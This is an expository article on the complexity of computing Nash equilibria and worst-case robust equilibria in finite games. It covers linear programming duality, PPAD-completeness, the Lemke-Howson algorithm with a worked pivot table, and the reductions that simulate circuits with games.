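# Computing Nash equilibria and robust equilibria in finite games: how hard each is, and which algorithms serve both

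## Finite games, best responses and worst-case players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people make choices and each person's result depends on everyone's choices. Its most common model is the *finite game*, which has finitely many players, finitely many actions for each, and a table that lists every player's payoff for every combination of actions. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one, provided players may randomise. His proof does not provide a fast way to find an equilibrium, and computer scientists have good reasons to think that no fast method exists for large games.

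A player in a Nash equilibrium relies completely on the payoff table and on a forecast of what the others will do. In a *robust equilibrium*, each player instead considers a set of payoffs, or of opponents' strategies, that seem possible, and picks the strategy whose worst result over that set is best. As in a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone, but gains are now measured in guaranteed payoff. This changes how players compute best responses, sometimes slightly and sometimes drastically. It also changes how hard it is to find an equilibrium, though the problem doesn't always become harder.

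### The stag hunt

*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) uses the stag hunt as an example. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. Player 1 picks the row, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 8, 8 | 0, 1 |
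| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is convenient to split the table into two matrices, $A$ for player 1's payoffs and $B$ for player 2's. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions; $x$ stands for player 1's and $y$ for player 2's. Player 1's *expected payoff* is the average of the entries of $A$, weighted by how often each cell comes up:

$$x^\top A y = \sum_{i,j} x_i\, a_{ij}\, y_j .$$

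If player 2 hunts stag with probability $q$, player 1 earns $8q$ on average from hunting stag and 1 from hunting hare. A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. Player 1's best response is therefore stag when $q$ is above 1/8 and hare when it is below, and at exactly 1/8 every strategy is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. This game has three: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 1/8.

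A *security strategy* maximises a player's payoff against the worst the opponent could do, without using a forecast of the opponent's choice. Here it is hare, which guarantees 1, whereas stag could give 0. The stag equilibrium gives each hunter 8, but it relies on each being nearly right about what the other will do. Most robust equilibria fall between relying on a forecast this heavily and ignoring it.

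### Why ranking the actions is enough for a Nash player

Finding a best response to known opponents is easy. Multiply the payoff matrix by the opponent's strategy, and the vector $Ay$ holds the expected payoff of each action. Then take the largest entry. Von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, gives a one-line proof that no mixture does better. Write $u$ for the largest entry of $Ay$. Since the probabilities in $x$ add up to 1,

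$$x^\top A y = u - \sum_i x_i\,\bigl(u - (Ay)_i\bigr).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so a mixture's expected payoff is never more than $u$. It equals $u$ only if every action played with positive probability has expected payoff $u$. In von Stengel's example, player 1 has three rows with payoffs (3, 3), (2, 5) and (0, 6), and player 2 plays the two columns with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The rows' expected payoffs are 3, 4 and 4, so any mixture of the second and third rows is a best response, and no mixture that includes the first row is.

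This gives a finite test for equilibrium, even though the definition covers infinitely many alternative strategies. A profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player has a single action that earns more than that player's current strategy. According to *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), Nash already used this condition in 1951. The condition holds for any number of players, because a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities even when it involves products of the other players' probabilities.

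The same best response also solves a small *linear program* (LP), a problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Here the LP is to maximise $x^\top(Ay)$ over all $x \ge 0$ whose entries sum to 1. Picking the largest entry of $Ay$ is simpler, but the LP formulation extends to problems that can't be solved that way.

Writing the test down for both players at once gives a system with a name. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two players' best-response payoffs. Then $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium when, for every row $i$ and column $j$,

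$$x_i \ge 0,\quad u - (Ay)_i \ge 0,\quad y_j \ge 0,\quad v - (B^\top x)_j \ge 0,$$

and in each pair, $x_i$ with $u-(Ay)_i$ and $y_j$ with $v-(B^\top x)_j$, at least one member is zero. Either a player leaves the action out, or the action is as good as any. A system of linear constraints with such either-or pairs is a *linear complementarity problem* (LCP). The survey *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) points out that the theory of these problems covers linear programming as well as two-player games. All the difficulty is in the either-or. As Goldberg notes, once somebody reveals which actions each player uses, the rest is an LP. But $m$ rows and $n$ columns allow up to $2^{m+n}$ ways of settling the pairs.

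### Two kinds of doubt

A *robust best response* replaces the expected payoff by its minimum over a set. What goes into the set depends on what the player doubts. One possibility is the payoffs: the player considers any matrix in an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal U$ possible, and solves

$$\max_x \; \min_{A' \in\, \mathcal U} \; x^\top A' y .$$

The other is the opponent's behaviour. The player expects $y$ but guards against every strategy $z$ in an *ambiguity set* $\mathcal B_\rho(y)$ around it, whose size is the *robustness radius* $\rho$:

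$$\max_x \; \min_{z \in \mathcal B_\rho(y)} \; x^\top A z .$$

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between its own work, which is about behaviour, and the older literature on *robust games*, in which payoffs depend on a parameter from outside the game. The set $\mathcal U$ is fixed, while $\mathcal B_\rho(y)$ changes with the opponent's strategy $y$. When $\rho = 0$, the ambiguity set contains only $y$, and the player is an ordinary Nash player. When $\rho$ is large enough for the set to contain every opponent strategy, the player uses a security strategy.

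For a single best response, the two kinds of uncertainty lead to the same problem. The player faces a set of possible payoff vectors, with one entry per action, and wants the mixed strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff. The distinction starts to matter when both players respond to each other and these sets change.

### Matching pennies, and how the single-action test fails

In matching pennies two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to show heads with probability 0.55, but thinks this could be off by $\rho = 0.1$ in either direction, so that the true probability $q$ lies anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. (With only two actions, the size of the shift is the total variation distance, a standard way to measure how far apart two distributions are.)

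Always showing heads earns $2q - 1$, and always showing tails earns $1 - 2q$.

| Player 1's strategy | Payoff if $q = 0.55$ | Worst payoff for $q$ in [0.45, 0.65] |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.1 | −0.1 (at $q = 0.45$) |
| Tails | −0.1 | −0.3 (at $q = 0.65$) |
| Even mix | 0 | 0 (at every $q$) |

Player 1 currently always plays heads and checks, as a Nash player could, whether any other single action would do better. Heads guarantees −0.1 and tails, the only other action, guarantees −0.3, so "always heads" passes this test. But it is not a robust best response, because choosing between heads and tails with a fair coin guarantees 0.

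Von Stengel's proof uses the fact that a mixture's payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs. Guarantees don't average that way, because the worst $q$ for heads and the worst $q$ for tails are at opposite ends of the interval, and no single $q$ is bad for both. The payoff against a fixed opponent is a linear function of $x$, so it always has a maximum at a corner, i.e. at a single action. The minimum of many linear functions is concave, and its highest point can lie well away from the corners.

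The opponent picks the worst $q$ for the mixture before the coin lands. If the opponent could instead see which side came up and then pick the worst $q$ for it, the even mix would be worth the average of −0.1 and −0.3, which is −0.2, and ranking the actions by their guarantees would work again.

The test still works for some worst-case players. If player 1 in the stag hunt expects a partner who hunts stag with probability 0.2, again give or take 0.1, a lower probability reduces the payoff of every strategy that includes stag and doesn't affect hare. The worst case for all of player 1's strategies is therefore 0.1, and the player can rank the actions against it. Stag guarantees 0.8 and hare guarantees 1, so the robust best response is hare, whereas the Nash reply to 0.2 is stag (1.6 against 1). In general, a worst-case player can rank actions this way when one element of the set is worst for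 all of the player's strategies.

Uncertainty about payoffs can make the test fail in the same way. Suppose one action has payoff 1 in rain and 0 in sunshine, another has the reverse, and the player knows nothing about the weather. Each action alone guarantees only 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2.

Whether any of this matters depends on the size of the set. Let $t$ be the probability that player 1 shows heads minus the probability of tails, so that $t = 1$ means always heads and $t = 0$ an even mix. The guaranteed payoff in matching pennies is $0.1\,t - 2\rho\,|t|$. The best choice is still always heads when $\rho$ is below $0.05$, and it switches to the even mix, which is also the security strategy, when $\rho$ is above $0.05$. The switch happens there because the interval first reaches $q = 1/2$ at $\rho = 0.05$, and the player can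 no longer be sure which side is favoured.

In a sense, these games are no longer finite. The strategy sets are still simple, but each player's payoff is now concave in their own strategy instead of linear. A game with convex, compact strategy sets and payoffs of this sort is called a *concave game*, and many proofs about robust equilibria rely on results about concave games.

### Turning max-min into one linear program

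A player who cannot rank actions has to solve the max-min problem another way. For the security strategy, the classical method is a linear program, which *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) explains. Once $x$ is fixed, the opponent can rank columns, so a single column is always among its most damaging strategies. The player therefore maximises a number $v$ subject to $v \le \sum_i a_{ij} x_i$ for every column $j$.

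The same trick works for a general *polytope* (a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities), with one constraint per corner, but the number of corners can be very large. For example, if thirty payoffs are each known only to within an interval, their possible values form a box with $2^{30}$ corners, more than a billion.

LP duality avoids listing them. Write the set as $Z = \{z : Gz \ge h\}$, and let $c = A^\top x$ be what player 1's strategy earns against each of the opponent's actions. The inner problem is to minimise $c^\top z$ over $Z$. Now suppose someone finds non-negative multipliers $w$, one per inequality, with $G^\top w = c$. Then for every $z$ in $Z$,

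$$c^\top z = w^\top G z \;\ge\; w^\top h .$$

So $w$ certifies a floor: whatever the opponent does inside the set, player 1 gets at least $h^\top w$. Different multipliers certify different floors. The theorem known as strong duality is that the highest certifiable floor equals the true minimum, with no gap. The inner minimum has therefore become a maximum over $w$, and two maximisations in a row are just one:

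$$\max_{x,\,w}\; h^\top w \quad\text{subject to}\quad G^\top w = A^\top x,\;\; w \ge 0,\;\; x \ge 0,\;\; \textstyle\sum_i x_i = 1 .$$

The program is jointly linear in $x$ and $w$. It has one variable per action and one per inequality, regardless of how many corners the polytope has.

Matching pennies is small enough to do by hand. The opponent's strategy $(z_1, z_2)$ satisfies $z_1 \ge 0.45$, $z_2 \ge 0.35$ and $z_1 + z_2 = 1$. Player 1's strategy earns $t$ against heads and $-t$ against tails. Give the two inequalities the multipliers $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the equation a multiplier $v$ of either sign. The floor is $v + 0.45\,w_1 + 0.35\,w_2$, with $v + w_1 = t$ and $v + w_2 = -t$. Substituting for $w_1$ and $w_2$ leaves

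$$\max_{t,\,v}\; 0.1\,t + 0.2\,v \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \le t,\;\; v \le -t,\;\; -1 \le t \le 1 .$$

At $t = 1$ the best $v$ is −1 and the floor is −0.1. At $t = -1$ the floor is −0.3. The optimum is $t = 0$, $v = 0$, with a floor of 0, which matches the table. The opponent must put at least 0.45 on heads and 0.35 on tails, and the 0.2 in front of $v$ is the remaining probability, which the opponent can put on whichever side hurts more.

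Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, present this as a standard recipe for a single decision-maker with uncertain data. One writes the worst case as an inner optimisation problem, replaces that problem with its dual, and drops the inner "min" or "max", since one feasible $w$ is enough. According to the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a robust LP over a polytope stays an LP, while one over an ellipsoid becomes a second-order cone program, which is still convex. Gorissen and colleagues also describe an alternative that avoids duality. It solves the problem for a short list of scenarios, finds the scenario that is worst for the resulting solution, adds it to the list, and repeats. They report that this often converges in a few rounds and can outperform the reformulation even for polytopes.

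The duality step requires the payoff to be linear in whatever the adversary controls. This holds with one opponent, but when several opponents deviate independently, the payoff contains products of their probabilities and the inner problem is no longer an LP. Lanzetti and colleagues get around this by letting each player guard against joint, possibly correlated, deviations of all the others, which enlarges the set of deviations but simplifies the mathematics.

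### Easy, hard, and PPAD

A problem is usually considered easy if it can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Solving LPs is easy in this sense, and so is computing a best response, or any robust best response that the recipe above turns into an LP of reasonable size.

*NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but finding one seems to require something close to trying every possible group. Thousands of such problems either all have fast algorithms or all lack them, because of *reductions*. A reduction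 from problem X to problem Y is a fast translation of every instance of X into an instance of Y, plus a fast translation of Y's solutions back, so a fast method for Y would give one for X. A problem is *NP-hard* if everything in NP reduces to it. Whether NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Fortnow is convinced that they don't, but he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

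Finding a Nash equilibrium is almost certainly not NP-hard. Roughgarden gives the argument, which is due to Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou. If satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true, reduced to finding an equilibrium, the reduction would turn any formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game into either a satisfying assignment or the answer "none exists". A formula with no satisfying assignment would still produce a game with an equilibrium, because every finite game has one. Anyone given that equilibrium could check it and translate it back into "none exists". Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short, quickly checkable proof that it is unsatisfiable, so NP would equal co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such proofs. Goldberg reports that complexity theorists find this almost as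 unlikely as P = NP.

Papadimitriou defined classes of problems by the reason a solution must exist. The class that fits Nash equilibrium is *PPAD* (for "polynomial parity argument, directed"), and its defining problem is *end of the line*. The problem concerns a directed graph whose nodes are all strings of $n$ bits. Two small circuits compute each string's successor and predecessor, so each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and the graph consists of separate lines, loops and isolated points. The all-zeros string starts a line, and the task is to find any other endpoint of a line.

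With three bits, the lines might be 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and 010 → 111. Then 110, 010 and 111 are all correct answers. An answer must exist because the line from 000 cannot branch or run back into itself, and there are only finitely many nodes. With 300 bits there are $2^{300}$ nodes, too many to draw the graph. The circuits give only the immediate neighbours of a node, and following the line one node at a time may take longer than the age of the universe.

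A problem belongs to PPAD if it reduces to the end of the line problem, and it is *PPAD-complete* if end of the line also reduces to it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Sandholm, 2026) proves another equilibrium problem PPAD-complete, so that problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, up to polynomial factors.

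PPAD-hardness is weaker evidence of intractability than NP-hardness. If P = NP, every PPAD problem is easy, but nobody has shown that P ≠ NP would make PPAD hard. Goldberg grants that the evidence is weaker for this reason, and because only a handful of PPAD-complete problems were known, compared with thousands for NP. The case for hardness is that the circuits in End of the Line can be arbitrary, and fast algorithms rarely work on arbitrary circuits. Roughgarden also cites work showing that sufficiently strong cryptographic assumptions imply that PPAD is hard.

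The argument against NP-hardness requires that a solution always exists and that it can be checked quickly. The first condition is not enough. Goldberg's example is the travelling salesman's shortest tour, which always exists but is NP-hard to find, and nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a given tour is the shortest. For Nash equilibria, the single-action test provides a quick check. That test doesn't work for worst-case players, and the LP from duality can replace it only where the player's set allows one. If the inner minimum is itself NP-hard to compute, even checking a proposed equilibrium may be intractable, and there is no guarantee that finding one is in PPAD.

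## Exact Nash equilibria in two-player games

Two players with fully known payoffs are the baseline for every robust variant, and even here the problem has an easy version and a hard one. One formula separates them. For a pair of strategies $(x, y)$, let $u$ and $v$ again be the two players' best-response payoffs. The players actually earn $x^\top A y$ and $x^\top B y$, so together they fall short of their best responses by

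$$u + v - x^\top (A+B)\, y .$$

This shortfall is never negative, and it is zero exactly when both players use best responses, so finding a Nash equilibrium means minimising it. The constraints are all linear: $u \ge (Ay)_i$ for every row, $v \ge (B^\top x)_j$ for every column, and $x$ and $y$ are probability distributions. The problem is not a linear program only because the objective contains the product of $x$ and $y$.

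### Zero-sum games are one linear program

In a *zero-sum game* one player's gain is the other's loss, so $B = -A$ and the product term vanishes, leaving an LP that minimises $u + v$. No constraint contains both $x$ and $y$, so this LP splits into two. Player 2's best reply to $x$ minimises player 1's payoff, so $-v$ is the payoff that $x$ guarantees, and minimising $v$ gives player 1's security strategy. Minimising $u$ gives player 2's. The two LPs are duals of each other, so by strong duality the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest payoff player 2 can hold them to.

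In a zero-sum game where player 1's payoffs are (3, 0) in the first row and (1, 2) in the second, playing the first row with probability 1/4 guarantees player 1 an expected payoff of 1.5, because the two columns give $3/4 + 3/4$ and $0 + 3/2$. If player 2 mixes the columns evenly, both rows give 1.5, so player 1 can't do better. These two security strategies form an equilibrium, and each player can find their own without predicting the other's. In the stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who plays their strategy from one equilibrium while the partner plays theirs from another may get nothing.

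Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, date the polynomial-time solution of two-player zero-sum games to 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid algorithm solves linear programs in polynomial time. They also recall John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's observation that any $n$-player game becomes a zero-sum game with $n+1$ players if the extra player's payoff is the negative of the others' total. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as general two-player games.

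When $A + B$ is not zero, the difficulty of the problem depends on the rank of $A + B$. If the rank is one, meaning that all rows are multiples of a single row, a polynomial-time algorithm still exists. For any constant rank of three or more, the problem is as hard as the general case. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) summarises these results.

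### The general game as a complementarity problem

When the product term doesn't cancel, one has to go back to the LCP, in which each action is either unused or a best response. Two unknowns, $u$ and $v$, clutter that system, and rescaling removes them. Adding a constant to every payoff changes no best response, so one may assume that $u$ and $v$ are always positive. Divide player 2's probabilities by $u$ and player 1's by $v$, and call the results $\bar y$ and $\bar x$. The best-response conditions become

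$$r = \mathbf 1 - A\bar y \ge 0,\quad s = \mathbf 1 - B^\top \bar x \ge 0,\quad \bar x, \bar y \ge 0,\quad \bar x_i r_i = 0,\quad \bar y_j s_j = 0 .$$

This is the same LCP without $u$ and $v$. The *slack* $r_i$ measures how far row $i$ is from being a best response, and $s_j$ does the same for column $j$. Dividing each strategy vector by its sum recovers the probabilities.

The rescaled problem also has one solution that isn't an equilibrium, with $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ both zero. Codenotti, De Rossi and Pagan (2008), in *An Experimental Analysis of Lemke-Howson Algorithm*, call it the artificial equilibrium. It is a good place to start because it satisfies every either-or condition and is known without a search.

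### Lemke-Howson, pivot by pivot

Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson's 1964 algorithm is still the standard exact method. The game from von Stengel's example, this time with both players' payoffs, shows how it works. Each action gets a number, called its *label*.

| | Left (4) | Right (5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Top (1)** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Middle (2)** | 2, 2 | 5, 6 |
| **Bottom (3)** | 0, 3 | 6, 1 |

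A point $(\bar x, \bar y)$ *has* an action's label if that action is unused or is a best response. An equilibrium has all five labels, and so does the artificial equilibrium, where every action is unused. The algorithm drops one label, here Middle's, and moves from corner to corner of the feasible region until it regains that label. Each move is a *pivot*, in which one weight rises until some slack or another weight reaches zero.

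| Pivot | Rising weight | What hits zero first | New point | Label now held twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\bar x_2$ (Middle) | $s_2$, when $\bar x_2 = 1/6$ | $\bar x = (0, 1/6, 0)$ | 5 |
| 2 | $\bar y_2$ (Right) | $r_3$, when $\bar y_2 = 1/6$ | $\bar y = (0, 1/6)$ | 3 |
| 3 | $\bar x_3$ (Bottom) | $s_1$, when $\bar x_3 = 1/4$ | $\bar x = (0, 1/8, 1/4)$ | 4 |
| 4 | $\bar y_1$ (Left) | $r_2$, when $\bar y_1 = 1/12$ | $\bar y = (1/12, 1/6)$ | none |

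In terms of the game, player 1 starts with Middle, and player 2's best response is Right, which pays 6. Label 5 is now duplicated, because Right is both unused and a best response, so the algorithm brings Right into use. Player 1's best row against Right is Bottom, which comes in next. Bottom's weight grows until Left is as good for player 2 as Right, while Middle's weight shrinks from 1/6 to 1/8 because Right has to stay a best response. Then Left comes in, and its weight grows until Middle is as good for player 1 as Bottom. Middle's label was the missing one, so the algorithm stops.

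Dividing each vector by its sum gives $x = (0, 1/3, 2/3)$ and $y = (1/3, 2/3)$. The rows have expected payoffs 3, 4 and 4 against $y$, and both columns have expected payoff 8/3 against $x$, so $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium.

If the algorithm instead starts by dropping Top's label, it reaches a different equilibrium, the pure equilibrium (Top, Left), in two pivots. The game also has a third equilibrium, $x = (4/5, 1/5, 0)$ with $y = (2/3, 1/3)$, which the algorithm doesn't reach from any of the five possible starting labels.

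### Why the path ends at an equilibrium

If ties never occur, exactly one variable reaches zero at each pivot, so every corner along the way lacks the dropped label and has exactly one other label twice. The algorithm can follow two edges from such a corner, one for each copy of the duplicated label. It arrives along one and leaves along the other. It can't return to a corner it has already passed, because that would require a third such edge. There are finitely many corners, so the path must end, and it can only end at a corner with all the labels.

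The path ends at a Nash equilibrium. It cannot end at the artificial equilibrium, because that point has only one exit and the path has already used it. It also cannot end at a point where only one player has positive weight. If $\bar x = 0$, every $s_j$ equals 1, so no column counts as a best response, and any column with positive weight would lack its label. This argument also proves that an equilibrium exists.

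It also proves that the number of equilibria is odd. With Middle's label missing, one path joins the artificial equilibrium to the equilibrium from the table, and another joins the game's two remaining equilibria. Ties complicate this, and deciding whether a game can produce them is NP-complete. In practice, implementations break ties by a fixed rule that mimics a tiny change in the payoffs.

The algorithm's moves join corners into paths, and we can compute each move quickly in both directions. This is very close to the end of the line problem, which also requires a direction for each move. The sign of a determinant gives that direction, so finding a two-player Nash equilibrium is in PPAD. The directions also give every equilibrium a sign, called its *index*, which is +1 if a directed path ends there and −1 if one begins there. In the example, the two equilibria that the algorithm can reach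 have index +1 and the third has index −1.

*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an equilibrium with index +1 in a game without ties is complete for PPADS. One reason to look for such an equilibrium is that it can be made the game's only equilibrium by adding actions that are inferior replies to it. PPADS is the variant of PPAD that accepts only the ends of directed lines as solutions, not their beginnings. It contains PPAD, but nobody has shown the reverse, so finding an equilibrium with index +1 may be harder than finding any equilibrium.

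### Long paths and short ones

Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed square games in which even the shortest Lemke-Howson path is exponentially long in the number of actions, so no choice of starting label helps. Collevecchio and colleagues cite a worst-case upper bound that grows as about $2.598^n$ for $n$ actions per player. With 20 actions per player, $2.598^n$ is around 200 million, whereas there are about $10^{12}$ ways to choose which actions each player uses. The best known algorithms for exact equilibria still take exponential time in the worst case.

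Typical games are much easier to solve. Codenotti and colleagues ran the algorithm on games with independent, uniformly random payoffs. In 7.5 million runs with 20 actions per player, the most common path length was two pivots, the minimum. Three quarters of the runs finished within 34 pivots, but more than 0.5% took over 200. The average path length grew roughly as the seventh power of the number of actions.

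The long tail comes mostly from unlucky starting labels. Trying every label and keeping the shortest path took the average down to about 2.8 pivots whatever the size of the game, with a maximum of 12 over 100,000 games with 40 actions. A practical version abandons a path after a fixed number of pivots and tries the next label. Its total number of pivots grew only linearly with game size, and it solved games well beyond 1000 × 1000, while the plain algorithm was limited to a few hundred actions. The plain algorithm did worse on *covariant* games, where the two players' payoffs in a cell are correlated.

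Large random games are usually easy to solve. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta proved that such a game very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses just two actions, and a direct search over pairs of actions finds it. This does not guarantee a fast average running time. If the search fails, the fallback is the Lemke-Howson algorithm, whose exponential worst case can dominate the average unless failures are exponentially rare.

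Collevecchio and colleagues showed that an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time on average for most random *win-lose games*, where every payoff is 0 or 1. If each payoff is 1 with probability $p$, the chance that no cell gives 1 to both players is $(1-p^2)^{n^2}$, which is smaller than $2.598^{-n}$ once $p$ exceeds about $0.977/\sqrt n$. Looking first for a cell that gives 1 to both players, and running Lemke-Howson only if there is none, therefore takes polynomial time on average. For smaller $p$, they look for equilibria that correspond to certain cycles in a graph of the game. Two narrow ranges of $p$ remain unsolved, and for random payoffs in general the question is still open after twenty years.

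### Finding the equilibrium that Lemke-Howson returns

A method that quickly finds the end of a long Lemke-Howson path is very unlikely to exist. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) showed that finding even one of the equilibria that Lemke-Howson could return, from any starting label, is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of NP.

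The upper bound holds because following the path requires remembering only the current corner. The proof of the lower bound starts from a variant of the end of the line problem in which the answer must be the other end of the line that starts at the all-zeros string. One can quickly check that a proposed answer is an endpoint, but there is no obvious quick way to check that it belongs to the right line. The proof then constructs a game whose Lemke-Howson path traces this line.

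The choice of starting label was an obstacle because each label starts its own path. Putting two copies of the game inside a larger one solved this. Whatever label the algorithm drops, at least one copy doesn't contain it, and the equilibrium restricted to that copy encodes the end of the line.

They proved the same for a more general family of methods, which start from a game with an obvious equilibrium and follow that equilibrium as the payoffs gradually change into those of the real game. Finding any equilibrium is therefore a very different problem from finding the one a given procedure would select. Some other selection criteria put the problem in different complexity classes again. For instance, finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

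### Making a game simulate a circuit

The Lemke-Howson algorithm shows that the two-player Nash problem is in PPAD. The harder half of proving PPAD-completeness is showing that a fast Nash solver would give a fast way to solve every end-of-the-line problem. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) proved this for games with four or more players. Two teams soon extended the result to three-player games, and then Chen and colleagues proved it for two-player games.

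The first step encodes the graph in a cube divided into $2^{3n}$ small cubes, each with one of four colours. A small cube's colour gives the direction in which a function pushes its points. These directions cancel only when all four are present, so the function has a *fixed point*, a point that it doesn't move, only near places where all four colours meet. Each line of the graph runs through the big cube like a wire. Colours 1, 2 and 3 meet along the wire, and colour 0 joins them only at a loose end, so finding a fixed point means finding an endpoint of a line. The grid is too large to write down, but a small circuit built from the graph's successor and predecessor circuits can compute the colour of any small cube.

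The next step is to replace the circuit's gates with players. Each player has two actions, 0 and 1, and the probability of playing 1 represents a number between 0 and 1. An addition gate has two input players, who play 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, an output player, who plays 1 with probability $t$, and a helper player.

- If the helper plays 0, the helper earns 1 for each input player who plays 1, which is $p + q$ on average.
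- If the helper plays 1, the helper earns 1 when the output player plays 1, which is $t$ on average.
- The output player earns 1 for doing the opposite of the helper and nothing otherwise.

In every equilibrium, $t = \min\{p+q, 1\}$. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) gives a short proof. If $t$ were smaller, the helper would strictly prefer 0 and the output player would respond by playing 1, so $t = 1$, a contradiction. If $t$ were larger than $p + q$, the helper would play 1 and the output player would play 0, so $t = 0$, again a contradiction. With inputs 0.3 and 0.4, the output player must play 1 with probability 0.7, and the helper mixes evenly, which leaves the output player indifferent. Attaching the gate doesn't affect the input players' incentives, because their payoffs don't depend on it.

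Similar gadgets subtract, copy, multiply by constants and compare. Connecting them into the circuit and copying its outputs back onto its inputs produces a game in which every equilibrium is a fixed point of the function. The circuit uses comparisons to find which small cube contains a point, but the comparison gadget is unreliable on the boundary between cubes. At an exact tie, the comparing player is indifferent and the output can be anything. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore evaluate the circuit at many nearby points, only a few of which can lie on a boundary, and average the results.

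This leaves a game with many players, each of whom interacts with only a few others. To reduce the number of players, Daskalakis and colleagues have each of four real players act for a group of gadget players, and use side bets to make each real player divide their probability about equally among the members of their group. This method doesn't extend to two players, so some researchers suspected that two-player games might be easy to solve.

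Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by encoding the numbers directly in two long mixed strategies. They begin with a version of matching pennies for very high stakes, in which player 1 wants to be in the same block of two actions as player 2 and player 2 wants to be in a different one. The stakes force both players to spread their probability almost evenly over the blocks. Player 1 can still divide a block's probability between its two actions in any proportion, and that division represents a number. Player 2's blocks serve as the helpers. Extra payoffs, too small to upset the spread over blocks, then implement the gates.

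More recent reductions also control how many equilibria the game has. Kontogiannis and colleagues match the endpoints of the lines, leaving aside isolated nodes, one to one with the equilibria of the constructed game. Abheek Ghosh, Paul Goldberg and Alexandros Hollender independently obtained such a matching earlier. A graph with a single line therefore becomes a game with a single equilibrium, so knowing that the equilibrium is unique is unlikely to make it easy to find.

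### How strong the evidence is

The completeness theorem shows that computing a two-player Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, but it doesn't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has found one, though AI systems have recently overturned several assumptions about what is hard. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Lance Fortnow's index of results that OpenAI's models had produced by October 7, 2026, includes a theorem about checking PPAD solutions, but its headings list no fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria.

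Completeness is also a worst-case result. The proofs use elaborately constructed games, but many simple-looking families are still hard. Collevecchio and colleagues list win-lose games and games with only a few non-zero payoffs in each row and column as examples.

Proving a more specific lower bound than "not polynomial" requires a stronger assumption. The usual one is the *exponential time hypothesis for PPAD*, which states that solving end of the line on $n$-bit strings takes time exponential in $n$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The similarly named exponential time hypothesis for the logic problem 3-SAT was refuted in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's new algorithm, which takes time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to polynomial factors.

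That doesn't refute the PPAD version, because it concerns a different problem and the saving in the exponent is smaller than the logarithmic factors the PPAD version already allows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) still uses the PPAD hypothesis for its lower bounds. But the analogy with 3-SAT was part of the hypothesis's appeal, and it now provides weaker support.

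### Random noise doesn't make the problem easy

The simplex algorithm for LPs also has exponential worst cases, yet it works well in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this in 2004 with *smoothed analysis*, which adds a little random noise to the numbers in the worst possible input and measures the expected running time. They proved a polynomial bound for the simplex algorithm. Since Lemke-Howson uses similar pivots, many people expected it to have one too.

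Chen and colleagues showed that adding a little noise to a game's payoffs almost certainly doesn't make exact equilibria easy to find. An exact equilibrium of the noisy game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, and they had proved that even approximate equilibria are PPAD-hard to find when the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. They conjectured, however, that noise of constant size would help.

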